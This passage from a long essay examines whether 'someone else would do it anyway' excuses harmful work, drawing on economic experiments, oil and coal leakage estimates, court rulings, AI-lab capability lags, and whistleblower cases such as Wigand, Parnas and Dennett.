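Group members who thought they were probably pivotal took the money much less often than those who thought they probably weren't. But participants gave their estimates just after choosing, so some may have adjusted their estimates to suit what they had done. For those participants, the belief would be a rationalization and not the cause of the choice.

Falk and colleagues tested this possibility in a second experiment, with 481 new subjects. Each could keep €10 or have €15 go to a charity for children with cancer. In groups of eight, the charity received €120 only if all eight gave up their €10. The result was similar. When people decided alone, 39.7 per cent kept the money. In groups, 58.3 per cent kept it, and no group raised the €120.

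The researchers also paid 87 uninvolved people to read the instructions and estimate how likely a group member was to be pivotal, with payment based on accuracy. On average, these spectators gave about the same answer as the group members, so the group members don't seem to have convinced themselves that they were replaceable. Nearly everyone overestimated the chance of being pivotal, which was about 0.2 per cent given how often people kept the money.

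The groups then learned whether anyone had destroyed their donation, and each member unexpectedly had to choose again. The share who kept the money rose by 12.5 percentage points. It rose by less than one point among people who decided alone, so repetition by itself did not make them more selfish.

In another version, group members chose one after another and knew what those before them had done. Overall, 72.1 per cent kept the money, and only two of the 30 groups saved their donation. Once somebody had destroyed it, only 8 of the 153 people who chose later gave up their €10, although this could no longer save the donation. Of those who went first, 43.3 per cent kept the money, about the same as people deciding alone. The first person to take the money can hardly blame the others, who never get a chance to show what they would have done. But in the second round, 76.7 per cent of those who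 went first kept it.

### When a norm condemns the act

The replacement excuse may work less well when people agree that the act is wrong. Bartling and Özdemir studied this in a series of experiments, which they reported in a working paper (2017) and a later paper (2023), both titled *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets*. When no social norm classed the selfish act as immoral, subjects were more inclined to act selfishly if somebody else could do so in their place. In 2017, Bartling and Özdemir claimed that subjects did not use the excuse at all when there was such a norm, which would mean that people use it only when they have little need for an excuse. By 2023 they claimed only that their data were "consistent with the possibility" that a clear norm can limit the excuse's effect. The later claim is safer, because failing to detect an effect does not show that there is none.

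Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman found in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* (2024) that people used the replacement excuse to do something they considered wrong. Their 2020 discussion paper of the same title describes markets of five buyers and five sellers in which every trade cancelled a donation of about €1.50 to UNICEF for measles vaccines. Most participants disapproved of this kind of choice, with 841 of 1,022 rating it socially inappropriate to take €1 for oneself instead of giving €1.50 to UNICEF.

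The researchers varied how much each person could trade. In one market, everyone could trade a single unit, so a trader who held back could reduce the total number of trades. A second market was three times as large and let each person trade three units, so each trader had about as much influence on the total as before. In the third, any trader could serve the whole market, so nobody could prevent a trade by refusing it. When a trade would cancel a donation for a tiny profit, 16 per cent of participants tried to make it in the first market, 32 per cent in the second and 83 per cent in the third. The third market cancelled about as many donations as if no trader had cared about the vaccines. Yet participants considered trading about equally inappropriate in all three markets, so more of them were acting against their own standards in the third.

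This result can't be explained by a few callous traders serving the whole market, because 83 per cent is far more than a few. When Ziegler and colleagues grouped people whose moral preferences were all close to the median, these groups traded just as much. The researchers also gave some traders selected information from earlier sessions to make them think that more of the others were trading, and these traders then traded more themselves. This is better evidence than the correlation between beliefs and choices in the mouse experiment, because here the researchers changed the belief and observed the effect.

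Ziegler and colleagues also had the people deciding alone repeat their choices as often as the traders did. An earlier dispute had shown why this was necessary. In 2013 Falk and Szech reported that 45.9 per cent of people would kill a mouse for €10 when deciding alone, compared with 75.9 per cent in a market. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir reproduced the difference but traced it to repetition, since the traders had chosen many times and those deciding alone only once.

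These results are compatible with those of Bartling and Özdemir, since a norm that limits the excuse in one setting may fail to do so in another. Abellan points out in *If I don't buy it, someone else will* that most experiments on the excuse, including Bartling and Özdemir's, took place outside markets. In a market, people can watch others break the norm. The traders still thought that cancelling donations was wrong, but they saw many trades take place. According to the discussion paper, they came to underestimate how much the other participants cared about the donations. Someone who follows a norm only as long as others do would then stop following it.

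This explanation is plausible but hard to distinguish from the replacement excuse. A trader who learns that many others are trading learns both that they would replace her and that they are ignoring the norm, and either could explain why she trades more. A missile engineer who sees hundreds of colleagues come to work every morning has the same two kinds of evidence. She may conclude that none of them has doubts, and if they never discuss their doubts, as at the Swedish arms company, she won't find out that some do.

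### Giving people the excuse in a sentence

In *Excuse My Behavior*, a preliminary draft for a conference of the labour economics institute IZA, Danzer and Holzmann (2025) changed only what people read and kept the market the same. They asked 2,369 people in Germany to make three choices between a cheaper product and one with lower carbon emissions. For transport, the options were a flight from Munich to Paris for €85 and a train for €110. The researchers carried out one choice for a fifth of the participants, who received the price difference if they had chosen the cheaper product. If they had chosen the lower-emission product, a donation paid for a matching cut in emissions.

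The first group read nothing extra. The second read some facts, such as that the flight and the train both had seats left and would run anyway. The third read the facts and the replacement excuse, that someone else might take the flight instead. The fourth read the facts and a *waste excuse*, that the seat might stay empty. The table shows the share of each group that chose the more polluting product.

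| Product | Nothing extra | Facts only | Facts and replacement excuse | Facts and waste excuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | 29% | 34% | 37% | 42% |
| Ordinary cotton T-shirt | 36% | 41% | 44% | 48% |
| Apples from New Zealand | 22% | 22% | 25% | 30% |

Danzer and Holzmann conclude that both excuses make people more selfish, but the evidence for the replacement excuse is weak. After adjusting for other differences between the groups, people who read this excuse were 5.5 percentage points more likely to choose the flight, and 5.4 points more likely to choose the T-shirt, than people who read nothing extra. But they had also read the facts, so it is fairer to compare them with the group that read only the facts. The excuse added about two points for each product over that group, a difference that chance could easily produce in groups of about 600.

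The waste excuse added eight or nine points on the same comparison. An oil engineer uses this excuse when she says it would be a waste to abandon a platform that is already standing. Perhaps it is more persuasive because it makes the harmful choice sound useful, whereas the replacement excuse can only make that choice sound harmless.

### Being replaceable without using the excuse

In one recent experiment, people were replaceable but made little use of the excuse. The experiment is in *Consumption Choices and Policy Preferences under Social Interdependence*, a dissertation by Danzer's co-author, Holzmann (2026). Participants could earn money by buying up to two products that caused carbon emissions. Some had the market to themselves, and others shared it with a second buyer who could purchase whatever the first one left. Total emissions were higher in the shared markets, apparently because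 the first buyers were reluctant to buy everything and the second buyers bought the rest, not because the first buyers thought their restraint was pointless. The first buyers may have held back out of fairness, since participants thought it less appropriate to buy everything when someone else was waiting.

Participants also voted on whether to put a price on the emissions. As with the chemists offered a ban on nerve gas, anyone who polluted only because others would do so anyway should have voted for the price. Instead, support was five points lower in the shared markets when the revenue went to the state budget, though it did not fall significantly when the money went to participants or environmental projects. Holzmann suggests that some voters thought it unfair to price others out of the market, so the lower support does not show that they were insincere.

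### From one choice to a career

Ziegler and colleagues' experiment is strong evidence that people restrain themselves less when they think others will do the harm anyway. But none of these studies can show how often that belief is true in the arms or oil industry, because in the laboratory researchers set the rules for whether someone else can step in. A missile engineer has to work out whether her company could fill her post.

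An engineer also decides over many years, with her salary and reputation at stake. The second round of the charity experiment suggests that people become more selfish once they learn that refusing achieves nothing. She seldom gets such clear feedback, because if she stays she never finds out whom the company would have hired instead. Her choice is also less private than that of the subjects in the mouse experiment, who received their money in sealed envelopes. Her neighbours may know where she works, and their disapproval might restrain her in a way the experiment could not measure.

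Researchers also assign subjects to groups, whereas employees have some choice about where they work. In their discussion paper, Ziegler and colleagues mention an experiment in which almost a third of subjects paid to make it less clear whether a questionable outcome depended on them. If employees behave similarly, some will prefer large teams where nobody can trace the harm to one person. The excuse would then affect which jobs they take as well as what they do in them.

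In the experiments by Falk and colleagues and by Ziegler and colleagues, the replacement did exactly as much harm as the person who refused would have done. Employees often claim that their replacement would do more harm. Boris Johnson made a similar claim as British foreign secretary in October 2016, when members of parliament wanted to suspend arms sales to Saudi Arabia. He told them that other Western countries would supply the weapons "with nothing like the same compunctions". Falk and colleagues suspect that such claims are often excuses, but they did not test this. An experiment could test it by making the replacement more harmful and checking whether people who took the job to do better actually behaved better.

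Falk and colleagues also quote Andrew Fastow, the former finance chief of the energy company Enron, who went to prison for helping to hide its losses. Fastow said that if he had refused, the company would have found someone else, "but that doesn't excuse it". He had already served his sentence and had good reason to sound sorry. Still, he believed that someone else would have done it and did not accept this as an excuse. The few people in Bonn who turned down the €10 even though they were sure the mice would die also rejected the excuse.

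## How much is replaced when a producer or a worker withdraws

The most careful estimates of how much others replace when a producer withdraws come from economists who study fuel supply. They call the replaced share "leakage" and study it because governments want to know whether leaving oil in the ground would help the climate.

### Why rivals rarely replace everything

Suppose the world uses 100 million barrels of oil a day and one producer closes fields that supplied 0.9 million of them. Buyers now want more oil than producers supply, so the price rises. The higher price leads rivals to pump more and some buyers to use less, until supply and demand match again.

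How much each side contributes depends on its *elasticity*, the percentage by which a quantity changes when the price changes by 1 per cent. Let e_s be the elasticity of rivals' supply and e_d the size of the elasticity of demand. If e_s is 0.6 and e_d is 0.3, a 1 per cent rise in price brings about 0.6 million extra barrels from rivals and cuts consumption by 0.3 million. Together these close the gap of 0.9 million, and rivals have replaced two thirds of the withdrawn oil. For any small cut, the substitution rate is

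*s* = e_s / (e_s + e_d).

The replacement rate reaches 100 per cent only if buyers would purchase the same amount at any price, or if rivals can expand without limit at the current price. Prest, Fell and colleagues (2023) derive the formula for this rate in *Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions* and call both conditions implausible. They add that the producer must otherwise have been going to sell the withdrawn oil, so closing a field that was about to shut down for lack of profit changes nothing.

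Replacement also happens when buyers withdraw. A driver who gives up her car lowers the price of petrol very slightly, so other people burn a little more. They replace e_d / (e_s + e_d) of the petrol she saves, or one third in the example. This share and the share replaced when a producer withdraws add up to one, so they can't both be high. An oil employee who believes that rivals would replace every barrel her company withdrew should therefore expect other buyers to replace almost none of the fuel saved by laws that reduce driving, and has good reason to support those laws. Resources for the Future's *Partners, Not Rivals* points out that studies of American oil drilling often stress this replacement, known as leakage, while studies of fuel economy standards typically ignore it.

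### Estimates for oil

Economists cannot observe a well in Texas making up for one that closed in Norway, so they estimate the elasticities and calculate the substitution rate from them. Prest and colleagues collected 21 estimates of how demand for crude oil responds to price, which ranged from 0.12 to 0.53 and averaged 0.33. Nine estimates for supply ranged from 0.25 to 0.55 and averaged 0.42. The averages give a substitution rate of 56 per cent. Combining the lowest supply estimate with the highest demand estimate gives 32 per cent, and the opposite combination gives 82 per cent. In both earlier examples of a careful oil producer, even 82 per cent is slightly too low for cleaner production to justify staying in business.

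They then ran 1.53 million simulations, varying the elasticities, the type of oil withdrawn and the type that replaced it. Withdrawing a barrel reduced total emissions in 98.7 per cent of them. An average barrel causes emissions equivalent to about 520 kilograms of carbon dioxide, and withdrawing it reduced total emissions by 220 kilograms. A barrel from Canada's oil sands causes about 650 kilograms, and withdrawing it reduced the total by about 350.

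The 98.7 per cent figure is only as reliable as the published elasticities. Prest and colleagues judged implausible and left out two very low estimates of the demand elasticity, 0.04 and 0.05, and one very high one. With a demand elasticity of 0.05 and an average supply elasticity, rivals would replace 89 per cent of the withdrawn oil. People respond slowly to oil prices because it takes years to replace a car or move closer to work, but the long-run response is the one that matters when a field closes for good.

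Fæhn, Hagem and colleagues (2014), in *Climate Policies in a Fossil Fuel Producing Country*, examined Norway, which then produced about 2 per cent of the world's oil. They assumed elasticities of 0.5 for both demand and supply from producers outside OPEC, the cartel of oil-exporting countries. Under these assumptions, other producers would replace 55 per cent of the oil Norway withdrew if OPEC set its output to maximize its income, and 51 per cent if OPEC behaved like any other competitor.

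Higher oil prices also push some users to coal and gas, which cancels roughly another 9 per cent of the saving. After a small adjustment for emissions from extraction, global emissions fell by 0.35 tonnes for each tonne of carbon dioxide that the unproduced Norwegian oil would have released. This figure fell to 0.20 when supply was twice as elastic as demand, and rose to 0.53 when demand was twice as elastic as supply. Fæhn and colleagues concluded that Norway could make a given cut in global emissions most cheaply by getting about two thirds of it from producing less oil and the rest from using less.

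In one of their cases, OPEC kept the oil price fixed by pumping an extra barrel for every barrel Norway withdrew, and the saving fell almost to zero (0.005 tonnes). A Norwegian engineer who says that others would replace all her oil is right only if something like this happened. But OPEC has not kept the price fixed. Oil fell from more than $100 a barrel in mid-2014 to less than $30 in early 2016.

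The effect of a withdrawal also depends on what other governments do. *Phasing out U.S. federal fossil fuel leases could yield real climate benefits*, from the Stockholm Environment Institute, describes Peter Erickson and Michael Lazarus's study of phasing out coal, oil and gas leases on American federal land. If countries did little else about the climate, other sources could replace most of the lost fuel, and the policy might cut carbon dioxide emissions by only 4 million tonnes in 2030. In a world with shrinking fossil fuel supplies and plenty of cheap renewable energy, it could cut them by 210 million tonnes.

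Other American estimates find incomplete replacement. Prest (2022), in *Supply-Side Reforms to Oil and Gas Production on Federal Lands*, calculated that banning new federal oil and gas leases would, after leakage, cut emissions by about a quarter as much as the government first expected from the Clean Power Plan, President Obama's programme for power stations. According to Resources for the Future's *How Would More Federal Oil and Gas Leasing Increase Global Emissions?*, a leasing boom would add the equivalent of about 1.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, with a likely range of 0.6 to 2.1 billion. Brian Prest worked on both estimates and on the 2023 study, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate research groups would be.

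Evidence from sanctions can overstate how much is replaced when a producer withdraws, because a sanctioned producer may keep producing. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) estimates that about nine tenths of the affected seaborne trade in Russian crude recovered after the disruption of 2022. Russia was still producing the oil, and finding new trading partners for existing oil is much easier than replacing lost production.

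### Gas and coal

Gas is harder to assess than oil because it competes with coal. If Norway produced less gas, some power stations might burn coal instead, which releases more carbon dioxide. Emissions could rise even if no other producer replaced any of the gas. Fæhn and colleagues left gas out of their analysis for this reason, and Prest and colleagues also considered only oil. A gas engineer therefore has a better argument than an oil engineer, but it depends on what her customers would burn instead, and it gets weaker as wind and solar power replace coal.

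Some of the most useful figures on coal come from a lawsuit. In 2010 the Bureau of Land Management, which manages much of America's federal land, was considering four new leases in Wyoming's Powder River Basin. They would extend the lives of two mines that together produced about a fifth of the country's coal. Burning the coal would release about 382 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, equal to 6 per cent of American emissions in 2008. The bureau concluded that refusing the leases would make no real difference to emissions because other mines would supply the coal.

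One of the bureau's main sources suggested otherwise. In a government forecast for 2030, a 52 per cent higher price for delivered coal reduced consumption by 16 per cent, and a 29 per cent lower price increased it by 7 per cent. These figures imply a demand elasticity of roughly 0.2 to 0.4. Even if other mines responded strongly to price, with a supply elasticity of 2, they would replace only 83 to 91 per cent of the coal.

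When the quantity withdrawn is very large, the part that nobody replaces can be large too, even at a replacement rate of 90 per cent. At that rate, refusing the leases would still have kept about 38 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year out of the air, before counting emissions from the gas that would have replaced some of the coal.

### What courts made of perfect substitution

Two environmental groups challenged the Wyoming leases, and the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit ruled for them in *WildEarth Guardians v. United States Bureau of Land Management* (2017). The court found nothing in the record to support the bureau's claim that other mines would easily replace the coal at a similar price. The court also called this assumption irrational because it contradicted basic principles of supply and demand. The bureau had itself written that the replacement coal would probably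 be more expensive, but denied that the higher price would affect how much coal people burned.

Wyoming offered a better defence, arguing that the replacement coal would come from the same region and cost no more. The court rejected this because the bureau had never made that claim and had indicated that the coal would come from elsewhere. The judges did not estimate a substitution rate or require the bureau to use an economic model. They ordered the bureau to redo its analysis but left the leases in place, and mining had already begun under three of them. E&E News' *Court spurns BLM’s ‘irrational’ approach to climate review* described the ruling as the first major decision by a federal appeals court to address perfect substitution directly.

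An Australian court went further in *Gloucester Resources v Minister for Planning* (2019). The company wanted to dig a coal mine near the town of Gloucester in New South Wales, and argued that if the mine were refused, steelmakers would get their coal from other mines. Judge Brian Preston found no proof that this would happen. He also held that a harmful project does not become acceptable because another project might cause the same harm. He refused permission for the mine, partly because of its effects on the landscape and the town.

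Preston's second point is a moral and legal judgement rather than an economic one, because it concerns what would follow if the replacement claim were true. The American judges did not go this far. Under the law they applied, an agency could choose the more harmful option if it gave honest and rational reasons.

Courts have sometimes accepted a replacement claim. In November 2024 a Dutch appeals court overturned an order for Shell to cut its emissions, most of which came from customers burning its products, by 45 per cent. One reason was that Shell could comply by no longer reselling fuel that other companies had produced, and other traders would then sell the same fuel. This is consistent with the economics, since a trader who stops reselling petrol takes none of it off the market, unlike a producer who closes an oil field.

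American judges now have less scope to examine such claims. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court told them to defer more to agencies' environmental reviews, and held that agencies need not study the effects of separate projects upstream or downstream of the one they are approving. The ruling may make a weak substitution argument easier to defend in court, but it does not change how much coal or oil rivals would replace.

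### Weapons

No comparable estimates exist for arms exports. Governments decide who may buy weapons, deals are often secret, and rival fighter aircraft are less interchangeable than barrels of oil. The evidence from individual cases is mixed.

The United States long refused to sell armed drones to several Middle Eastern governments, and some of them, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, bought Chinese ones instead. Tony Blair's claim that someone else would supply the weapons was right about those drones. But when Germany restricted arms exports to Saudi Arabia in 2018, it also held up a planned British sale of 48 Typhoon fighters, which contain German parts. When Germany dropped its objection in January 2024, Saudi Arabia had shown interest in French fighters but had not ordered any.

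The difference probably comes from how much else a buyer has to change. An air force that flies Typhoons needs compatible spare parts and missiles, and pilots and mechanics trained on the aircraft, so changing suppliers is slow and expensive. A government buying its first armed drones has none of this to replace. A missile engineer can therefore ask whether her company's customers could use a rival's missile on the aircraft they already own.

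### Workers who refuse

The formula for oil also applies to a labour market. When people refuse to design missiles, the company has to raise pay to attract others, and it may hire fewer designers as a result. Suppose that a 1 per cent rise in pay attracts 3 per cent more applicants and leads employers to cut their hiring by 0.5 per cent. In this made-up example, others replace 3/3.5, or 86 per cent, of the withdrawn labour. People are often easier to replace than oil because workers can change employers in a few months, while a new oil field takes years to develop.

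There is some evidence that refusals cost employers money. In *What Price the Moral High Ground?* (1996), the economist Robert Frank asked final-year Cornell students to choose between pairs of similar jobs. Nearly nine in ten would rather write advertisements for the American Cancer Society than for Camel cigarettes at the same salary. The median student wanted an extra $15,000 a year to switch to Camel. Students may not behave this way once they have rent to pay, but Schneider and colleagues found that work people see as immoral pays more, which suggests that employers do face this reluctance.

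The same wage premium is also evidence that employers can find replacements, since a cigarette company can fill a post by paying more. If enough people refuse, the work becomes more expensive and the company may do less of it, but a premium can't show how much less. A single refusal changes pay by far too little for anyone to notice, but it still has an effect on average, as closing one small oil well does.

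A replacement may not do the same work as well as the person who left. Simon Jäger and Jörg Heining studied about 34,000 unexpected deaths of workers at small German firms. After a death, the firms on average paid the worker's colleagues more and kept them longer. Firms that could easily hire someone equivalent would have no reason to do this. The effect was stronger where few people with the right skills were available locally.

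Losing scientists can do lasting damage. After the Nazis took power in 1933, they dismissed more than a thousand academics because they were Jewish or politically unwelcome. *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares the effects of these dismissals on university departments with those of Allied bombing. Before 1945, the loss of a tenth of a department's scientists reduced its research output about four times as much as the loss of a tenth of its buildings. The bombed departments recovered after the war, but those that had lost scientists were still producing less decades later.

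These dismissals probably caused a larger loss than a single engineer's resignation would, because Germany lost many people at once, including some of the best scientists in the world, and its government had driven away many of those who could have replaced them. Waldinger also found in an earlier study that scientists who stayed did not become less productive when their colleagues were dismissed, so one departure need not make the rest of a team less productive.

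Germany also lost more than the world did, because many of the scientists carried on working abroad. Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Waldinger found that patenting by American inventors rose by 31 per cent in the fields of the chemists who fled to the United States. A missile designer who leaves for a rival company may likewise harm her old employer without reducing the number of missiles in the world.

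Studies of scientists' deaths avoid this problem, since the scientist can't move elsewhere. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues found that after 112 leading life scientists died early, their collaborators' published output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8 per cent and did not recover. A later study by Azoulay and others found that people who had not worked with the dead scientists then published more in the same fields, often drawing on different ideas. An employee who leaves may therefore change what her field works on even if she does not change how much it produces.

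### AI companies that stop

If a frontier AI company stopped, other companies would probably still build equally capable models, so the important question is how much later they would do so. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from many tests into a single measure of capability. In October 2025 it estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed the most capable models by about three months on average. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Companies also keep the lead for less time than they once did. OpenAI's GPT-4 stayed ahead for about a year after its release in March 2023, but the leading company has changed often since then.

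One company's absence could delay AI by longer than these lags of a few months, because the lags come from a world in which that company exists and its rivals can learn from it. Rivals can read its papers, hire its staff, train their own models on its models' answers, and see which expensive ideas are worth trying.

Suppose Company A reaches some level of ability in January and Company B reaches it in April. If B worked independently, A's absence would have delayed that level by three months. If B saved six months by copying A, it would have arrived in October without A, and the delay would have been nine months. The delay would also have been longer than three months if B spent more money because it feared falling behind A.

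The delay could also be shorter than the lag. A frontier company uses scarce chips and researchers, which other companies could have if it stopped. It is a buyer of these, so the formula for withdrawn demand applies. Chip factories can't change their output much in the short run, so rivals would take nearly all the chips it gave up. If A's researchers and chips had gone to B from the beginning, B might have got there in February.

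But chips are only part of what a company contributes. The German dismissals suggest that an unusually good team may be hard to rebuild even when its members find other jobs. A team that breaks up may also lose ideas that none of its members would have developed alone. AI companies seem to think that some researchers are very hard to replace. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered a few of them pay packages worth more than $100 million.

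Epoch's figures therefore support the claim that no single company can keep a capability to itself for long. They can't show how fast the field would move without one of its leaders, and this hasn't been tested because no leading company has yet withdrawn for good. Someone who argues that her AI company doesn't affect the field's pace would need evidence about how much its rivals copy it, how much it makes them spend, and where its staff and chips would go if it withdrew.

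| Case | Estimated substitution rate | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Crude oil, worldwide | About 56%; 32 to 82% across the elasticities used | How much buyers cut back when oil becomes more expensive |
| Norwegian oil | 51 to 55%; nearly 100% if OPEC holds the price fixed | How OPEC responds |
| Gas | No reliable estimate | Whether users would switch to coal or to renewable energy |
| Wyoming coal | 83 to 91% if other mines respond very strongly to price | How much coal other mines could supply, and at what price |
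| Arms exports | No reliable estimate; apparently high for some drones | Whether customers can switch suppliers easily |
| Most employees | Probably high, but no direct estimate for contested industries | How many qualified people are willing to do the work |
| Leading scientists | Often well below 100% for their own department or research team | Whether they continue the work elsewhere |
| A frontier AI company | Unknown | How much rivals depend on it, and who would get its staff and chips |

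## What distinguishes those who refuse, resign or report

A missile engineer who comes to think her company is doing wrong can decline the job or a particular task, object to her managers, resign, or tell outsiders what she knows. These acts affect the company differently. If she declines or resigns, the company loses her labour, which it can often replace. If she objects or discloses, she supplies information, and someone hired in her place would probably not write the same memo or call the same journalist. People can resign without disclosing anything, as Rotblat did when he left Los Alamos, and someone who leaks documents may keep her job for years.

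### Jeffrey Wigand

Wigand had worked in health care for 17 years when a recruiter suggested Brown & Williamson, the American cigarette subsidiary of BAT. According to *The Man Who Knew Too Much* (Brenner, 1996), the company offered him $300,000 a year and a research department of 243 people. BAT's head of research said he wanted a cigarette to compete with Reynolds's Premier. Wigand told his brother he would have a chance to make a difference. He also thought earning a lot of money would make his wife happy.

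Wigand's doubts grew over four years. After BAT's scientists met in Vancouver to discuss reducing the risks of smoking, the company cut about 15 pages of minutes to three. Wigand said the president, Thomas Sandefur, told him to stop talking about a safer cigarette because it would expose the company to trouble over everything else it sold. The company denied this. His children asked him whether he killed people. In late 1992 he read that coumarin, an additive in the company's pipe tobacco, caused tumours in rats and mice. He wanted it removed at once, but by his account Sandefur worried about sales, and the company's toxicologist would not support Wigand in writing. The company fired him in March 1993.

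Wigand objected inside Brown & Williamson but never resigned, and he did not go public at once. The company sued him for breach of contract and threatened his medical benefits, which he needed because his daughter had spina bifida. He signed a lifelong confidentiality agreement. When a Justice Department lawyer questioned him, he testified that he knew of no fraud by the company, and later said he had followed its legal department's advice. He told Brenner that he would probably have "gone away" if the company had left him alone.

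Other people helped Jeffrey Wigand change his mind. Lowell Bergman, a *60 Minutes* producer, paid him to explain another company's papers, then spent more than a year winning his trust. The Food and Drug Administration asked for his advice in confidence. Thousands of pages that a paralegal had copied from a law firm supported his account. He testified in November 1995, and *60 Minutes* broadcast his interview the following February, after CBS had held it back for fear of a lawsuit. By then he was teaching at a high school for a tenth of his old salary. He had received death threats, his marriage was breaking up, and investigators had compiled a 500-page dossier on his character. He later said he would do it again, according to Penn Today's *The man who smoked big tobacco*.

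Victor DeNoble also spoke only after losing his job. Philip Morris hired him in 1980 to look for a nicotine substitute that would be easier on the heart. He found that rats would press a lever to give themselves nicotine, but the company made him withdraw a paper on the finding and closed his laboratory in 1984. He told Congress about this work in 1994, after Philip Morris had released him from his confidentiality agreement. Once a company has fired someone, it has to rely on contracts and lawsuits to keep him quiet.

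### David Parnas

Parnas, a computer scientist, had worked on software for the US Navy since the early 1970s. In May 1985 the Pentagon invited him onto a panel advising the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI, or "Star Wars"), President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. Panel members earned $1,000 a day. In *Warum ich an SDI nicht mitarbeite* (Parnas, 1987), he recalled being told that the programme was a way out of the arms race. He attended one meeting, spent two weeks writing down the problems, and resigned on 28 June.

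Parnas published his reasons in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985). The software would have to tell warheads from decoys, but the enemy would design both and could change them on the day of the attack, so programmers couldn't know exactly what to write. They also couldn't test the system under realistic conditions before a nuclear war, or correct it during one. Programmers flew out to ships to fix other military software, but a nuclear war would be over too soon for that kind of repair. Parnas concluded that nobody could ever have good reason to trust the system, even if it happened to work.

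Others on the panel disagreed with Parnas. Charles Seitz told the Los Angeles Times that he was not convinced either way (*Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel*). He and the panel's chairman, Danny Cohen, later defended the project in a public debate at MIT. Bowyer (2002) turned this debate into teaching material in *“Star Wars” Revisited* and thinks Seitz did not refute Parnas, because he explained how to organize the software but not how anyone could test it. This seems right, but the government had asked the panel to look for solutions, so an expert who thought there might be one had a good reason to stay.

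Parnas did not object to weapons in general. When he resigned, he argued that the money would be wasted and that scientists had a duty to tell the president so. Many scientists privately agreed that the system Reagan had described wasn't real. In *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* (Parnas, 1987), he reported that they kept telling him "but it is good for my laboratory". His technical judgement therefore did not separate him from them.

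He could also leave without losing his livelihood, because he was a professor and the panel was a side job. He expected to lose his military contracts but kept them. In 1987 he won an award for professional responsibility. Richard Ruquist, an employee of a missile-defence contractor, resigned the same year to criticize the programme publicly. In *Why I Walked Away From Star Wars* (Ruquist, 1988), he wrote that the decision had "profoundly affected me, my family, and my career". Thousands of academics signed a pledge not to accept money from the programme. They had less to lose than Ruquist, but by refusing together they made it harder for the government to replace any one of them.

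### Caroline Dennett

Dennett ran a small British consultancy that surveyed oil workers about safety. She began working for Shell in 2011, after the Deepwater Horizon disaster killed 11 workers on a rig drilling for BP. For 11 years, her job was to help prevent similar accidents.

In May 2022, the day before Shell's annual meeting, she ended the contract and explained why in a video and in an email to about 1,400 people at the company. She accused Shell of causing "extreme harms" while it continued to expand oil and gas production. Shell had promised in its safety programme to do no harm, and she had come to think that it could not keep this promise while damaging the climate, even if it protected its workers. She said her decision was prompted by Extinction Rebellion, a protest group that had been urging Shell's staff to leave. Shell replied that it was determined to reach net zero emissions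 by 2050 and that thousands of its people were working on it.

Shell was a major client, so she lost income by leaving, but she kept her business. She acknowledged that many people in the industry could not afford to leave. Her email revealed no secrets, since Shell's production plans were already public, and it mattered mainly because of who sent it.

Wigand, Parnas and Dennett each accepted the work for a stated purpose. Wigand's was a safer cigarette, Parnas's an end to the nuclear threat, and Dennett's the prevention of harm. Each could then check whether the work served that purpose. The missile engineer who is proud of sparing bystanders may come to do the same. But three cases can't show how often this leads people to act, since plenty of other employees notice that their work falls short of its purpose and stay.

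### What people predict and what they do

Most people expect that they would refuse an unethical request. Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul Van Lange tested whether people do in a 2012 study of 149 students in Amsterdam. An experimenter described a planned study of sensory deprivation and said that earlier participants had panicked and hallucinated. He asked each student to write a cheerful message persuading friends to take part, without mentioning these effects, and then left the room. The student could write the message, refuse, or report the study to an ethics committee by putting a form in a box.

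The researchers described the same situation to 138 other students and asked what they would do.

| Response | What students predicted they would do | What students did |
|---|---|---|
| Obey | 3.6% | 76.5% |
| Refuse | 31.9% | 14.1% |
| Report to the committee | 64.5% | 9.4% |

Personality tests barely distinguished the three groups, but only 14 people reported the study, too few to reveal anything but a large difference. The students also had just a few minutes to think, whereas an employee has months. Still, the gap between prediction and behaviour is too large to dismiss. Outsiders who are certain they would have walked out of a tobacco laboratory are probably wrong about themselves, and employees who promise to resign if their company ever crosses a line may be too.

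Research on real workplaces has a similar problem. In 2005 Jessica Mesmer-Magnus and Chockalingam Viswesvaran combined 26 samples covering 18,781 people and found that characteristics of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing were all more closely related to whether people *said* they would report than to whether they did. Studies that ask people about imaginary cases therefore make whistleblowers look more predictable than they are.

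### Fairness, loyalty and resentful colleagues

People who report wrongdoing usually have to put fairness above loyalty to somebody. In a 2013 study, Adam Waytz, James Dungan and Liane Young asked 74 people to describe a time when they had reported unethical behaviour, and 61 others to describe a time when they had kept quiet. Those who had reported it used ten times as many words about fairness as those who had kept quiet, and half as many about loyalty. People may choose such words afterwards to justify what they did, so the researchers also had participants write about the value of either fairness or loyalty. Those who wrote about fairness were then more willing to report others.

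Loyalty can be a real obligation as well as an excuse for cowardice. An engineer may owe something to colleagues who trained her or who would lose their jobs if a contract fell through. She may also see objecting as loyal to the company, as Wigand did when he assumed that his company's other scientists would share his values.

Colleagues often don't thank someone who refuses. Benoît Monin, Pamela Sawyer and Matthew Marquez reported four experiments on this in 2008. In one, people who had taken part in a racist task disliked someone who refused to do it, but people who had only watched did not. The participants disliked the person who refused because they expected that person to look down on them. This effect disappeared when they had first written about a trait or value important to them, presumably because doing so made the reproach less threatening.

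The first person on a missile team to refuse may therefore get the least sympathy from colleagues who share her doubts but kept working. If she wants them to join her, it would help not to imply that they are worse people than she is.

### Evidence, role, allies and money

Personality probably matters somewhat. Wigand told Brenner that he had a "very bad problem" of saying what was on his mind, and a more agreeable man might have dropped his objection to the coumarin. But he had the same personality during the four years he worked there and the almost three years between his firing and his speaking publicly, and the changes over that time were largely in his circumstances.

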